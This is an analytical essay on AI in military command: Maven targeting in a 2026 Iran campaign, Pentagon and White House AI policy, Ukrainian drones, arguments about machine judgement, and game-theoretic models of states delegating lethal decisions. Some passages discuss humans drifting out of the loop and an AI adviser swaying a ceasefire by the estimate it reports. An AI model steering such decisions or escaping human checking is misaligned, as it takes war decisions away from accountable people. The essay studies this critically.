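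The purpose of the strikes is harder to establish than their number. The White House listed more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones among the 13,000, but those figures don't measure how far the strikes changed Iran's behaviour. Shashank Joshi of The Economist, quoted by Defense One, saw "operational excellence" in the campaign but no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the aims of the war. Maven's speed may make this problem worse. The software can turn a damage report into a new target list within minutes, so a staff can always find something else to bomb, and a commander who lacks a strategy may welcome that.

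AI contributed to the wider campaign. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technology specialists built prototypes of dozens of apps alongside US Transportation Command staff during the war. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven can also draft courses of action, but gave no specific examples from Iran. The Pentagon has not disclosed any use of AI to draft plans for whole phases of the war.

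### American policy favours speed

The Pentagon had decided to adopt AI faster before the war began. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name, which told the armed forces to become "AI-first". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to do what its developers and users intend, so the strategy accepts some risk that military AI will not do so.

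Hegseth ordered officials to get the latest AI models to the forces within 30 days of public release. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI would face a funding review. He also launched seven priority projects, including Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the military's name for the targeting cycle.) Agent Network is therefore meant to cover much more of a general's work than Maven is known to have done in Iran.

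President Donald Trump followed on 5 June with a memorandum on AI in national security. The public text of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) promises new models only "without delay". Kane and Chaudhry write that it mandates them within a month, but that rule comes from Hegseth's strategy. Trump left the rule in place, so the difference matters little in practice. Both documents push officials to adopt new models before anyone has had much time to test them.

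Trump's memorandum is more conservative about command. It keeps commanders responsible and accountable, and defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals. Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Department of War. The Senate Armed Services Committee has backed a bill that would write a similar requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

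"Appropriate" is open to interpretation, and the directive is about weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines data and selects targets should count as a weapon system too. I think this is right. Otherwise a military could require human judgement about each missile but set a much lower standard for the software that selects which buildings the officer sees.

Progress has been slower than ordered. Hegseth wanted the first demonstrations of the seven projects within six months, by July. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. Some of the work may be secret, but the Pentagon wants to show off its speed and would probably have announced a success. Adoption is also patchy. Rogelberg (2026) found in June that fewer than half of the Pentagon's employees were using AI.

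Testing is a larger concern. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, after its dispute with Anthropic. Kane and Chaudhry say it has not added the staff and facilities to evaluate so many models. They also complain that Trump's memorandum names no office responsible for making sure AI is reliable. This is a little unfair, because Trump gave the Secretary of War and intelligence chiefs 120 days to produce testing methods and a strategy for managing the risks, though he gave them no new money for it.

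Developers are also trying to speed up the steps that are already quick. In June, Tucker (2026) reported on software agents that would give US commanders new target options "within seconds". This could help a commander whose target has just moved, but it would do little for one who already has more targets than missiles.

The most expensive change is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Hegseth told Congress in April that it was coming. The Pentagon was then asking for about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from roughly $226 million (Inside Government Contracts, 2026). The command should open in late 2027 and will promote the use of autonomous and robotic systems across the services, according to *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the work, as *Internal Pentagon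 memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December.

The Autonomous Warfare Command will oversee autonomous weapons, but AI will not run it. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also create its own component command. In the short run, autonomous warfare will therefore need more headquarters, and presumably more generals. The new command could still greatly affect how much is delegated to machines later, because it gives autonomous systems a powerful advocate with a large budget. The US regional command for Latin America set up a separate body with the same name in April.

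### Ukraine and China

Ukraine uses AI closer to the front line. Its forces share a digital map called Delta, which combines reports from drones, satellites and soldiers. Software also helps them spot Russian vehicles in drone video, and it can steer some attack drones for the last few hundred metres. The pilot picks a vehicle, and the drone keeps following it even if jamming cuts the radio link.

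Ukraine therefore gives a machine control at a stage when, in the American system, a person has usually finished deciding and a guided weapon is on its way. The Ukrainian software has more autonomy during the attack itself, but its decisions are much smaller, such as how to follow a truck rather than which brigade to reinforce. Jamming and a shortage of soldiers give Ukraine strong reasons to automate more, since it could fly more drones if they didn't need pilots. The two approaches overlap, because American staff have used Maven to support Ukraine since 2022.

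Much less is known about China. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe an Integrated Command Platform that lets units share intelligence and coordinate across services, roughly the problem that Maven addresses. How much AI it contains, and how well it works, is not public. RUSI's researchers include China among the countries where AI has become integral to modernising targeting, without giving details. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no Chinese equivalent of the Iran campaign. Its "virtual commander" was a research project, so it is weak evidence of what a Chinese general uses at work.

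Ross Coffman, a retired American general, says in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are aiming to replace humans with AI. But his example is a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. That would be dangerous, but it replaces a sentry rather than a general. Claims like his also help to justify faster American adoption of AI, so they need better evidence than he provides.

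### Who decides now, and who might decide in 2030

Cooper has said that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot". David Petraeus, a retired general who once held Cooper's job and later ran the CIA, thinks that by 2030 armies will have AI staff officers that "never sleep, never eat, never take a break". Unlike Cooper, he also expects the first networks in which autonomous sensors send data to a central command system that directs weapons with little or no human involvement, according to TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026).

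Cooper and Petraeus can both be right for now, because Cooper is describing current practice and Petraeus is making a forecast. Cooper can't bind his successors to his "always", though. Petraeus's AI staff officers are close to existing, since agents can already draft plans and summarise intelligence. His self-directing network would be a bigger step. He doesn't explain how armies would test one, and he says the United States has yet to make some of the institutional changes needed.

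Cooper's assurance also covers only the end of the process. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026), who both work at the Pentagon's National Defense University, argue that AI filters the information commanders see and so shapes their options. A commander could make every final decision and still never learn about a better option that the software ranked 200th.

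American targeting in Iran was mainly at the second of the four degrees of delegation, in which AI drafts and people choose. AI appears to have only advised on the direction of the whole campaign. The third degree, in which AI decides within limits set by people, exists in narrow jobs. Some air-defence systems have had automatic modes for decades, and Ukraine's self-steering drones come close to this degree. There is no public sign that any state allows AI to set the aims of a war.

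David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling it. An army could move from the first to the second without noticing. If officers in Iran rejected one in five of Maven's proposals, they were clearly making decisions, but a rejection rate of one in a thousand would mean either that the proposals were excellent or that the officers had more or less stopped checking them. The Pentagon could test whether officers are checking by including deliberately wrong targets in its exercises and counting how many they catch.

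## Is a commander's judgement something AI can supply?

During the Iran campaign, AI drafted lists of targets and officers chose among them. If choosing is just a harder kind of calculation, a more capable AI could do it too. Many scholars of war think choosing takes a different ability, which no machine can supply. Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US Army War College monograph, has a foreword written with help from AI, according to a note below it. The foreword warns that armies won't gain an advantage by replacing military judgement with faster computation.

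### Cheap prediction, expensive judgement

The most precise argument against replacing commanders comes from Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), an economist and a political scientist. *Artificial Intelligence in War* divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape in a photograph is a missile launcher. Judgement means deciding how good or bad each possible result would be. In The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, they give the example that AI can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

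The argument, which they developed further in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), has four premises:

1. Recent advances in AI are advances in prediction.
2. When something becomes cheaper, whatever people use with it becomes more valuable, as cheap bread raises the demand for butter.
3. People use predictions together with good data and clear judgement.
4. War is short of both, because information from combat is unreliable and people disagree about what matters.

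They conclude that the more armies rely on AI, the more human judgement will matter. They also expect the division of labour to vary by task:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear aims** | AI can take over, as in logistics and administration | AI is risky, because it may attack the wrong target |
| **Difficult aims** | People and AI work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

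The Iran campaign fits this table quite well. AI did the most in finding and sorting targets, where CENTCOM had plenty of data, and it had no known part in setting the campaign's aims.

The premise about prediction has held up less well. In 2020 the best-known AI systems classified pictures and played games. Today an officer can ask a language model how to weigh a bridge against a hospital and get a considered answer. Goldfarb and Lindsay could reply that the model is only predicting what a thoughtful person would write, but an army may not care about the difference if the prediction is good enough.

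Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion also depends on defining judgement more narrowly than soldiers do. Soldiers credit a general with good judgement for sensing that the enemy's left flank is about to collapse, but Goldfarb and Lindsay would call that a prediction. AI could therefore take over much of what armies admire in commanders, even if judgement in the narrower sense stayed with humans.

Even if judgement becomes more valuable, the number of people exercising it may not grow. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that when people can specify their judgement in advance, machines can apply one person's decision to many situations, which tempts organisations to concentrate decisions at the top. They expect most of war to be too varied for this, so even junior soldiers will have to make political judgements. If they are wrong, the number of generals could fall even as judgement becomes more valuable.

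### Does command need a kind of reasoning that AI lacks?

Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general* that command needs abduction, which means finding the best explanation for a handful of facts. Machine learning instead works by induction, finding patterns in past cases and extending them to new ones.

Suppose the nightly raids on the port stop. A system with data on 50 raids might link the pause to bad weather, as is usually the case, and predict that the raids will resume when the sky clears. An officer notices that the enemy has also moved its fuel trucks north, and that a prisoner was carrying a map of another harbour. She guesses that the enemy is about to attack somewhere else, which nobody could have worked out from the 50 raids.

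Hunter and Bowen argue that war demands abduction, that machine learning performs only induction, and that neither kind of reasoning can substitute for the other. If all three premises hold, no amount of data or computing power will produce an AI general.

The claim about machine learning is the weakest. How a system learned doesn't settle what it can do. People also learn from experience, and some become good at abduction. A current language model, given the trucks and the map, would very probably suggest an attack elsewhere. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes how AI's solutions to important open problems in mathematics helped change the mind of a forecaster who had doubted that it could produce new insights. Hunter and Bowen limited their argument to "narrow" AI and added in an endnote that general AI exists only in science fiction, a claim that was easier to defend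 in 2023 than it is now.

They are right, though, that this kind of reasoning is hard. In the mission-analysis test described earlier, language models often missed the points that a planner had to infer. The reasoning is also harder to check than a mathematical proof, because a commander may never learn why the raids stopped.

Lindsay (2023) argues that military automation works only in stable institutional conditions, which war tends to lack. A system trained on the spring's raids may face different drones and a different enemy commander by autumn. But human experience goes out of date too, and developers can retrain a model faster than an army can retrain its generals. Lindsay joked that war at machine speed "is just 10 years away, and it always will be". The Iran campaign suggests that targeting has already reached that speed, although CENTCOM had probably prepared many of its targets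 in peacetime.

### Clausewitz and the body count

Much of this scepticism goes back to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) takes three principles from him: numbers leave out courage and the will to fight, each side reacts to the other in ways that nobody can predict with certainty, and information in war is often wrong. Clausewitz also insisted that war serves a political purpose. If the government changes that purpose during the fighting, an excellent plan may become pointless within days.

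These are good reasons to think that command is difficult, but they don't show that people do it better than machines could. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, cites the German blitzkrieg and Ukraine's resistance in 2022 as events that defied prediction, but the experts who failed to predict them were human. He also cites Tolstoy, who thought that commanders get too much credit for victories that depend on soldiers, weather and luck. If Tolstoy was right, a general's talent matters less than Clausewitz believed, and an army would lose less by replacing generals with machines.

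Clausewitz gave numbers some weight, calling superior numbers the most common element in victory. Gallitelli cites work on 752 battles that supports using force ratios and casualty estimates. Using numbers is more harmful when they replace the commander's aim.

Robert McNamara, who had worked at Ford, ran the Pentagon from 1961 to 1968 and tried to make its decisions more rational through systematic analysis. In Vietnam, captured territory meant little, so the military measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors. Even honest counts would not have measured how determined the Viet Cong were to keep fighting. Gallitelli cites a later study by General Douglas Kinnard, which found that only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure.

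Gallitelli retells an old joke about this period. In 1967, Pentagon officials entered the numbers of ships, tanks, helicopters and guns into a computer and asked when the United States would win. The computer answered that the United States had won in 1965.

People have pursued the wrong measure of success without AI, but AI could pursue it much more efficiently. A system designed to maximise the number of enemy vehicles destroyed would recommend against every ceasefire, because it would destroy none during one. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) argues that militaries increasingly fight a one-dimensional digital representation of the enemy. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, adds that judgement risks becoming a formality when people associate success with the speed and scale of targeting.

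A capable AI might also have audited the body counts for McNamara better than anyone else. It could have compared the reported deaths with captured documents and the enemy's recruitment, and warned him that the counts were false. But the counting went on even though, if Kinnard's figure is right, hardly any commanders believed in the measure, so better analysis might not have helped much if nobody wanted to hear it.

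### Can AI learn what the commander wants?

Supporters of AI command can accept that people must set the aims and still argue that machines can do the rest. Armies already use the commander's intent to delegate in this way, and a general could perhaps give it to an AI as well as to a brigade commander.

The difficulty arises when the general's intent doesn't cover the situation. The general defending the port has ordered the force to protect the fuel pier first, but has said nothing about a hospital ship that arrives during a raid. A good subordinate tries to predict what the general would want, and an AI that had studied hundreds of the general's past decisions might do this well. An army could test this by giving the same 100 dilemmas to the general, a trusted deputy and an AI, and comparing their answers.

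Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect the AI to do worst in unusual cases, where people can't specify their judgement in advance. Sometimes even the general doesn't know what to do until the case arises, such as when a hospital ship appears. The AI could then ask the general, if there is time and the radio works. Goldfarb and Lindsay also point out that leaders motivate people and give them common values, which a written statement of intent does only partly.

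Another risk is that an AI model shared by every headquarters could misread a commander's intent in the same way at all of them, whereas a brigade commander who misreads it ruins only one brigade's attack. Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy’s Complaint* asks whether an army that relies on AI at every level would be decentralised, or would just have centralised its decisions in an imperfect model.

### What forecasting contests show

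If much of command is prediction, AI's forecasting record matters. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

Metaculus separately compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the summer gap at 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. A team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points, so a general would need to know which bots to trust.

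The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July about a different test. For some questions, however, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price, which they can copy. *The copier line* (2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. A commander trying to predict whether the enemy will counterattack has no such price to use.

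The contests still undermine some of the strongest claims against AI. The Internet Governance Project wrote in 2025 that machines "cannot enter" the domain of strategy, partly because they can't model the minds of allies or adversaries. But AI systems matched professionals on questions about politics and business, which they could hardly have done with no idea of what people would do. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks people often use judgement as a substitute for analysis that would take too long. A tired military staff working at night takes many such shortcuts. An AI agent can do in half an hour what would take De Neufville a week, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

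But contest questions are easier than a commander's in some respects. An organiser writes each one, with a deadline and a rule for settling it. In the spring contest, for example, forecasters had to estimate how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A commander has to work out which questions to ask, and language models did worst on a similar task in the mission-analysis test. An enemy may also change its plans to surprise a commander, a problem that forecasters of Tesla's deliveries don't face.

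A commander also has to compare forecasts about different choices, such as whether a town will fall if the army attacks tonight and whether it will fall if the army waits three days. The army can try only one, so nobody will learn whether the other forecast was right. War games can compare the two, but only as well as they imitate the real enemy.

The contests are therefore good evidence that AI can advise a general on the chance of a well-defined political event, such as a change of government. They are much weaker evidence that it can choose a plan, and they can't show whether it would choose the right aims. De Neufville thinks the real challenge may be using forecasts, because decision-makers also need to know why an event is likely and what would change that likelihood.

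### AI may command soldiers before it replaces them

Military planners often compare a team of people and machines to a centaur, with a human head and an animal's body. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, think AI will increasingly direct human soldiers, making the team more like a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body.

AI has advanced faster than robotics, so some argue that an army could replace its generals and their staffs before its infantry. Finding and ranking targets is easier for a machine than carrying ammunition through mud or clearing a building. Amazon already divides work this way in its warehouses, where software directs people to the items they need to collect.

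Sparrow and Henschke think AI could end up in command without armies ever deciding to put it there. At first, an AI battlefield assistant only gives advice. If it is usually right, and can draw on drone and sensor data that the soldiers can't see, a soldier who ignores it puts the whole squad at risk. Its advice then gradually gains the force of an order. This happens sooner in faster combat, because people have less time to disagree. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Demise of Natural-Born Killers through Human-Machine Teamings Yet to Come*, similarly describes people moving from in the loop to on the loop and then falling off it, in strategic decisions as well as tactical ones. An article in War on the Rocks describes a future in which commanders carry out an AI's strategies without understanding them.

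An AI general would lead a minotaur army. Sparrow and Henschke say this isn't yet feasible, because simulations don't represent real weapons, ground and people accurately enough for AI to learn command by playing war games. Building a simulator that accurately predicts when a frightened battalion will run away would be a far greater achievement than building the Air Force's planning tools.

Sparrow and Henschke take the moral objections to AI generals seriously. One is that an AI general might use people as cannon fodder. Another is that even a careful one could not respect soldiers as people or take part in the give and take of reasons that makes authority legitimate. They answer that human generals also send soldiers to die for larger purposes, sometimes in ways the generals couldn't justify to those soldiers. They still feel that something is wrong with letting machines do it, but they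 note that anyone who accepts autonomous weapons will struggle to explain why a machine may kill people but not command them.

They presume that civilian leaders would set an AI general's objectives. Heather Roff's *The Strategic Robot Problem* (2014) gives a reason to doubt this would be enough. Roff thought the debate about killer robots focused too much on whether they could spare civilians and neglected how militaries choose targets. Roff argued that drawing up a target list is inherently strategic, so a machine that does it takes over part of command and makes the human role redundant. When software ranks targets by importance, as Maven did in Iran, whoever defines "important" has set part of the strategy.

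### A ceasefire offer

Suppose the army that depends on the port is attacking a town with a railway junction. At noon on the fourth day, the enemy offers a 72-hour ceasefire starting at midnight. Deciding whether to halt involves both forecasts and value judgements.

| Question | Type | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the enemy honour the ceasefire? | Forecast | Intelligence staff or AI |
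| Will an attack take the town, and how many people will die? | Forecast | Military staff or AI |
| How much stronger will the defenders be after 72 hours? | Forecast | Military staff or AI |
| How many deaths is the town worth? | Value | Government |
| How much risk of a trick is acceptable for a chance of peace? | Value | Government |

Let *p* be the chance that the enemy will honour the ceasefire. Let *G* be how much better halting would be than attacking if the offer is genuine, and *L* how much worse it would be if the offer is a trick. The army should halt if:

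*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose the best forecast is 40%. The right decision still depends on the values:

| The government's view | Halt if *p* is above | Decision at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine ceasefire would gain four times what a trick would cost | 20% | Halt |
| The gain and the cost are equal | 50% | Attack |
| A trick would cost four times what a genuine ceasefire would gain | 80% | Attack |

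This supports Goldfarb and Lindsay, because three governments with the same forecast can reasonably disagree. A better AI that moved the estimate to 45% wouldn't change any of their decisions. But if an AI could tell almost for certain whether the offer was genuine, all three would halt for a genuine offer and attack if it was a trick. Better forecasts can therefore make value choices matter less, though a government that wanted the town more than peace would attack even if the offer was genuine.

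Generals have no special right to make the value choices. A local commander might agree to a short truce to collect the wounded, but the government decides whether to pause the war. Generals mainly contribute military forecasts, and AI may eventually forecast better than they do. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is therefore a stronger case for keeping ministers than for keeping generals.

Ministers could try to delegate their part too by telling an AI to accept any offer with at least a 30% chance of being genuine. That rule might be out of date by the time an offer came, for example if the enemy had since taken hundreds of hostages and was offering to release them. Ministers also have little need to delegate here, since they have 12 hours to meet. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) recommends keeping a human in the loop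 for "commitment-sensitive decisions", which surely include a ceasefire.

Even if an AI could predict what ministers or voters would choose, perhaps better than the ministers could, it wouldn't be entitled to choose for them. In a democracy, ministers have authority over war because citizens can question and remove them. Wisdom is neither necessary nor sufficient for that authority. The Australian National University's policy report *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025) warns that opaque algorithms could weaken the legitimacy of decisions to use force. A cabinet that continued an offensive because of a 40% estimate it couldn't explain would struggle to justify the deaths to the families of those killed.

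Even a system that only makes forecasts can have a lot of power. If the government's threshold is 50%, an adviser who reports 45% instead of 55% has in effect continued the war. Human generals already have this power, and one who has spent months preparing an offensive may be too ready to see a trick. Ministers could check the general's estimate against a separate one from an AI, and ask for the reasons behind both.

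The enemy also has to forecast whether the attacking army will really stop. *Lethal autonomous weapons and jus ad bellum proportionality* (Roff, 2015) argues that autonomous weapons would damage the chances of a peaceful settlement so much that even a clear case of self-defence wouldn't justify a war fought with them. Few invaded countries would accept that conclusion. AI could also increase the enemy's trust, because an AI-directed force might observe a midnight ceasefire more punctually than thousands of exhausted soldiers, some of whom might not have heard about it.

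## Why would a state take its officers out of the decision?

An officer defending the port against a missile may have 30 seconds to decide, while ministers considering a ceasefire may have 12 hours. The port's drones may also lose contact with their pilots. Conditions like these give a state practical reasons to let machines decide, even if its leaders would rather not. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, expect those reasons to prevail. They want the United States to lead in developing "empowered military AI", which makes lethal decisions independently.

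### The pressures to delegate

The best-known argument is speed. Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016) reports that Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, described an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed its gun, then waited for a soldier to pull the trigger. Kendall said automating that last step would take "nothing".

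In December 2023 Kendall, by then Secretary of the Air Force, put it more bluntly, saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*, he said people could watch what the AI was doing but would lose if they tried to intervene, which would make their supervision a weak safeguard.

In Small Wars Journal, Lacey applies similar reasoning to the whole opening battle. He expects AGI to shrink the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to microseconds. If two forces with AGI meet, he argues, the one that slows down for a human will be shattered at that moment. This follows only if a delay of seconds is fatal at every level of command, which Lacey asserts but doesn't show.

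Speed could even make up for bad judgement. Paul Scharre led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. His 2016 slides, *Ground Robotics*, quote Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, asking how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines turned out to decide faster, even if badly.

Suppose two missile launchers find each other at the same moment, and each has one missile. A machine controls the enemy's launcher. It fires at once and hits 70% of the time. A careful officer controls the other launcher and hits 95% of the time, but the enemy's missile lands before she fires. She can fire only if the enemy misses, so she destroys the enemy's launcher about 29% of the time. If she handed control to a machine with the same speed and accuracy as the enemy's, it would destroy the enemy's launcher 70% of the time.

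Fast but bad decisions win this duel because the side that shoots first can stop the other from shooting back. They would do much worse at choosing which town to attack, since a bad choice made sooner usually can't stop the enemy from carrying out a better one.

Work himself wanted people to stay in charge. According to Breaking Defense's *Iron Man, Not Terminator* (2016), he pictured software that would make a human more capable, and he doubted that the best commander would be one who always listened to the machine. Kendall accepted that people working with machines might beat machines alone, but he wasn't sure how long that advantage would last.

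In air defence, people are already too slow to respond to some attacks. The American missile-defence systems Patriot and Aegis have long had fully automated modes for attacks that are too fast or too numerous for humans to handle, according to Breaking Defense (2024). It also reports that Pentagon policy has never required a human in the loop. In 2016, Scharre counted at least 30 countries with weapons of this type. But these weapons defend bases, ships and vehicles, and people nearby supervise them.

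A state with large numbers of machines also needs enough people to control them. Lacey writes that one person in a DARPA experiment could control 110 drones 97% of the time, and that China then announced a figure of 200. At DARPA's ratio, even a million drones would need only about 9,000 operators, which a large country could train.

Coordinating the operators would be harder. Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, explains that each level of an army usually combines three to five smaller units, because nobody can directly manage a hundred subordinates. With five subordinates per commander, 9,000 operators would need six layers of command, and reports from the front would have to pass through all of them. AI could coordinate thousands of drones directly. The pressure to remove officers would therefore fall first on those in the middle, who mostly pass information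 up and orders down, and only later on the general at the top.

Jamming is a reason to let drones choose their own targets even when there is plenty of time. A drone that loses its link can fly home, continue towards its last target (as some Ukrainian drones already do), or choose a new one. Suppose jamming cuts off 75 of 100 drones, and pilots hit with 80% of the remaining 25, for 20 hits. If the 75 could find their own targets and hit 40% of the time, they would add 30 hits. Software half as accurate as the pilots would more than double the total, though some of the misses might land on civilians.

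Lacey would extend this to command, with AI agents travelling alongside the swarms in case communications fail. Armies already prepare for broken radios by telling junior officers the commander's intent, but a swarm has no junior officer on board. Delegating command this way also gives the enemy some control over when the force stops answering to people, because the enemy can jam its links.

Hill and Gerras add that Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations and falling birth rates, so machines could replace the soldiers they will lack. This is a good argument for automating drivers, pilots and sentries, but a weak one for automating generals, because no country lacks people who want that job. The shortage gives a state a reason to automate command only indirectly, when a smaller army wants each person to control more machines. Hill and Gerras also think authoritarian rulers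 want forces that cannot rebel.

The last pressure is the fear that a rival will delegate first. Hill and Gerras write that "simple game theory" will push Russia and China to develop empowered military AI because they fear an American lead. American officials have the same fear about their rivals. Kendall warned in 2016 that others would automate and "are not going to be as constrained as we are". Scharre's slides quote Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff. Gerasimov thought a fully robotic unit might soon be possible and asked how Russia should fight a robotic enemy.

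States can act on this fear even if it is exaggerated. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that press reports almost certainly both overstate AI's role in the Iran campaign and frighten America's adversaries. A Chinese planner can't easily tell how many of Maven's targets an officer really checked, and may assume few or none.

### A game between two states

The "simple game theory" doesn't always lead to Hill and Gerras's conclusion. Suppose each of two rival states can keep its officers deciding (K) or delegate to AI (D). A state does best if it alone delegates and worst if only its rival does. Delegating also risks accidents, which count as a loss of *c*. The table shows what the first state gets, and the game is the same for its rival.

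| | Rival keeps (K) | Rival delegates (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **First state keeps (K)** | 3 | 0 |
| **First state delegates (D)** | 4 − *c* | 2 − *c* |

If *c* is 0, the first state should delegate regardless of what its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps its officers and 2 instead of 0 if the rival delegates. The rival reasons the same way, so both delegate and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept their officers. This is a prisoner's dilemma, presumably the game Hill and Gerras have in mind.

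| Accident cost | If the rival keeps | If the rival delegates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Delegate (4 against 3) | Delegate (2 against 0) | Both delegate |
| 1.5 | Keep (3 against 2.5) | Delegate (0.5 against 0) | Both keep or both delegate |
| 2.5 | Keep (3 against 1.5) | Keep (0 against −0.5) | Both keep |

At 1.5, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so the result depends on trust. Let *q* be the chance that the rival will keep its officers. Keeping is better if:

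3*q* > (4 − *c*)*q* + (2 − *c*)(1 − *q*)

This simplifies to *q* > 2 − *c*. When *c* is 1.5, a state should keep its officers if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. When *c* is 1.2, it would have to be more than 80% sure.

That much trust is hard to get. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer is approving each attack or the software is set to automatic. A state could honestly keep its officers in the decision in peacetime and change the setting in the first minute of a war. Hill and Gerras think arms control will probably fail to stop these systems but could still prevent a costly arms race. They want the United States to build the systems itself so that it can negotiate from strength. But in the middle case, building them lowers the rival's estimate of *q*, which could cause the outcome the United States is trying to guard against.

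The two states may also have different values of *c*. If the rival cares little about accidents and its *c* is 0.5, it will delegate whatever the other state does. A state with a *c* of 1.5 will then delegate in response, because a payoff of 0.5 is better than 0. A state with a *c* of 2.5 would still keep its officers and accept the disadvantage.

In this game, *c* is the expected harm from the AI's mistakes, beyond the harm officers would have caused. It covers shooting down friendly aircraft, sinking the ferry, being hacked, and starting a fight that no government wanted. If there is a 10% chance of an accident that would do 25 units of harm on the same scale, *c* is 2.5. If a government wrongly puts that chance at 1%, it thinks *c* is 0.25 and delegates. If both governments make this mistake, each expects a payoff of 1.75 but gets −0.5 on average.

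Mistakes of that size are easy to make. Serious accidents are rare in peacetime, so there are few to learn from, and militaries have seldom used even their automated air defences in battle. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, which nobody had planned for. Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear* (2017) quotes Work as saying that the military had never networked enough AI systems to see how they would interact. He also said that the military would learn what an enemy's AI was really like only in battle. He recommended thorough operational testing, but no test range can include the enemy's real software. The companies and offices that build a system also have reasons to report a low *c*.

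A government could also underrate AI, because people notice a machine's mistakes more than the ones it prevents. Kendall flew in an F-16 under AI control and judged it as good as the experienced pilot in the other aircraft. In July 2026 he said the military should let AI decide whom to kill once it does so better than a person and testing has given enough confidence in it, according to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026). If AI made fewer serious mistakes than officers, *c* would be negative. If *c* were −1, both states would get 3 from delegating, the same as they now get from keeping their officers.

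Before AI gets that good, though, making it safer could make the world worse for a while. Suppose engineers reduce *c* from 2.5 to 0.9. Each system is now much safer, but both states have a reason to delegate whatever the other does. They each get 1.1, down from the 3 they each got when the systems were so dangerous that neither state dared to use them. Safer AI is still worth having, but to avoid this loss the states would also have to find a way to trust each other.

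### Most military decisions are slower than this

One assumption in the game is that a state gains a lot if it is the only one to delegate. Whether it does depends on how much of the available time its officers use. The figures below are illustrative.

| Decision | Time available | Time an officer needs | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at an incoming missile | 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 50% |
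| Redirect drones after their target moves | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 20% |
| Move an air-defence battery | 6 hours | 15 minutes | 4% |
| Choose the next town to attack | 3 days | 2 hours | 3% |

Removing the officer helps a great deal with the decision in the first row and hardly at all with the one in the last. Generals work mostly on decisions like those in the last two rows.

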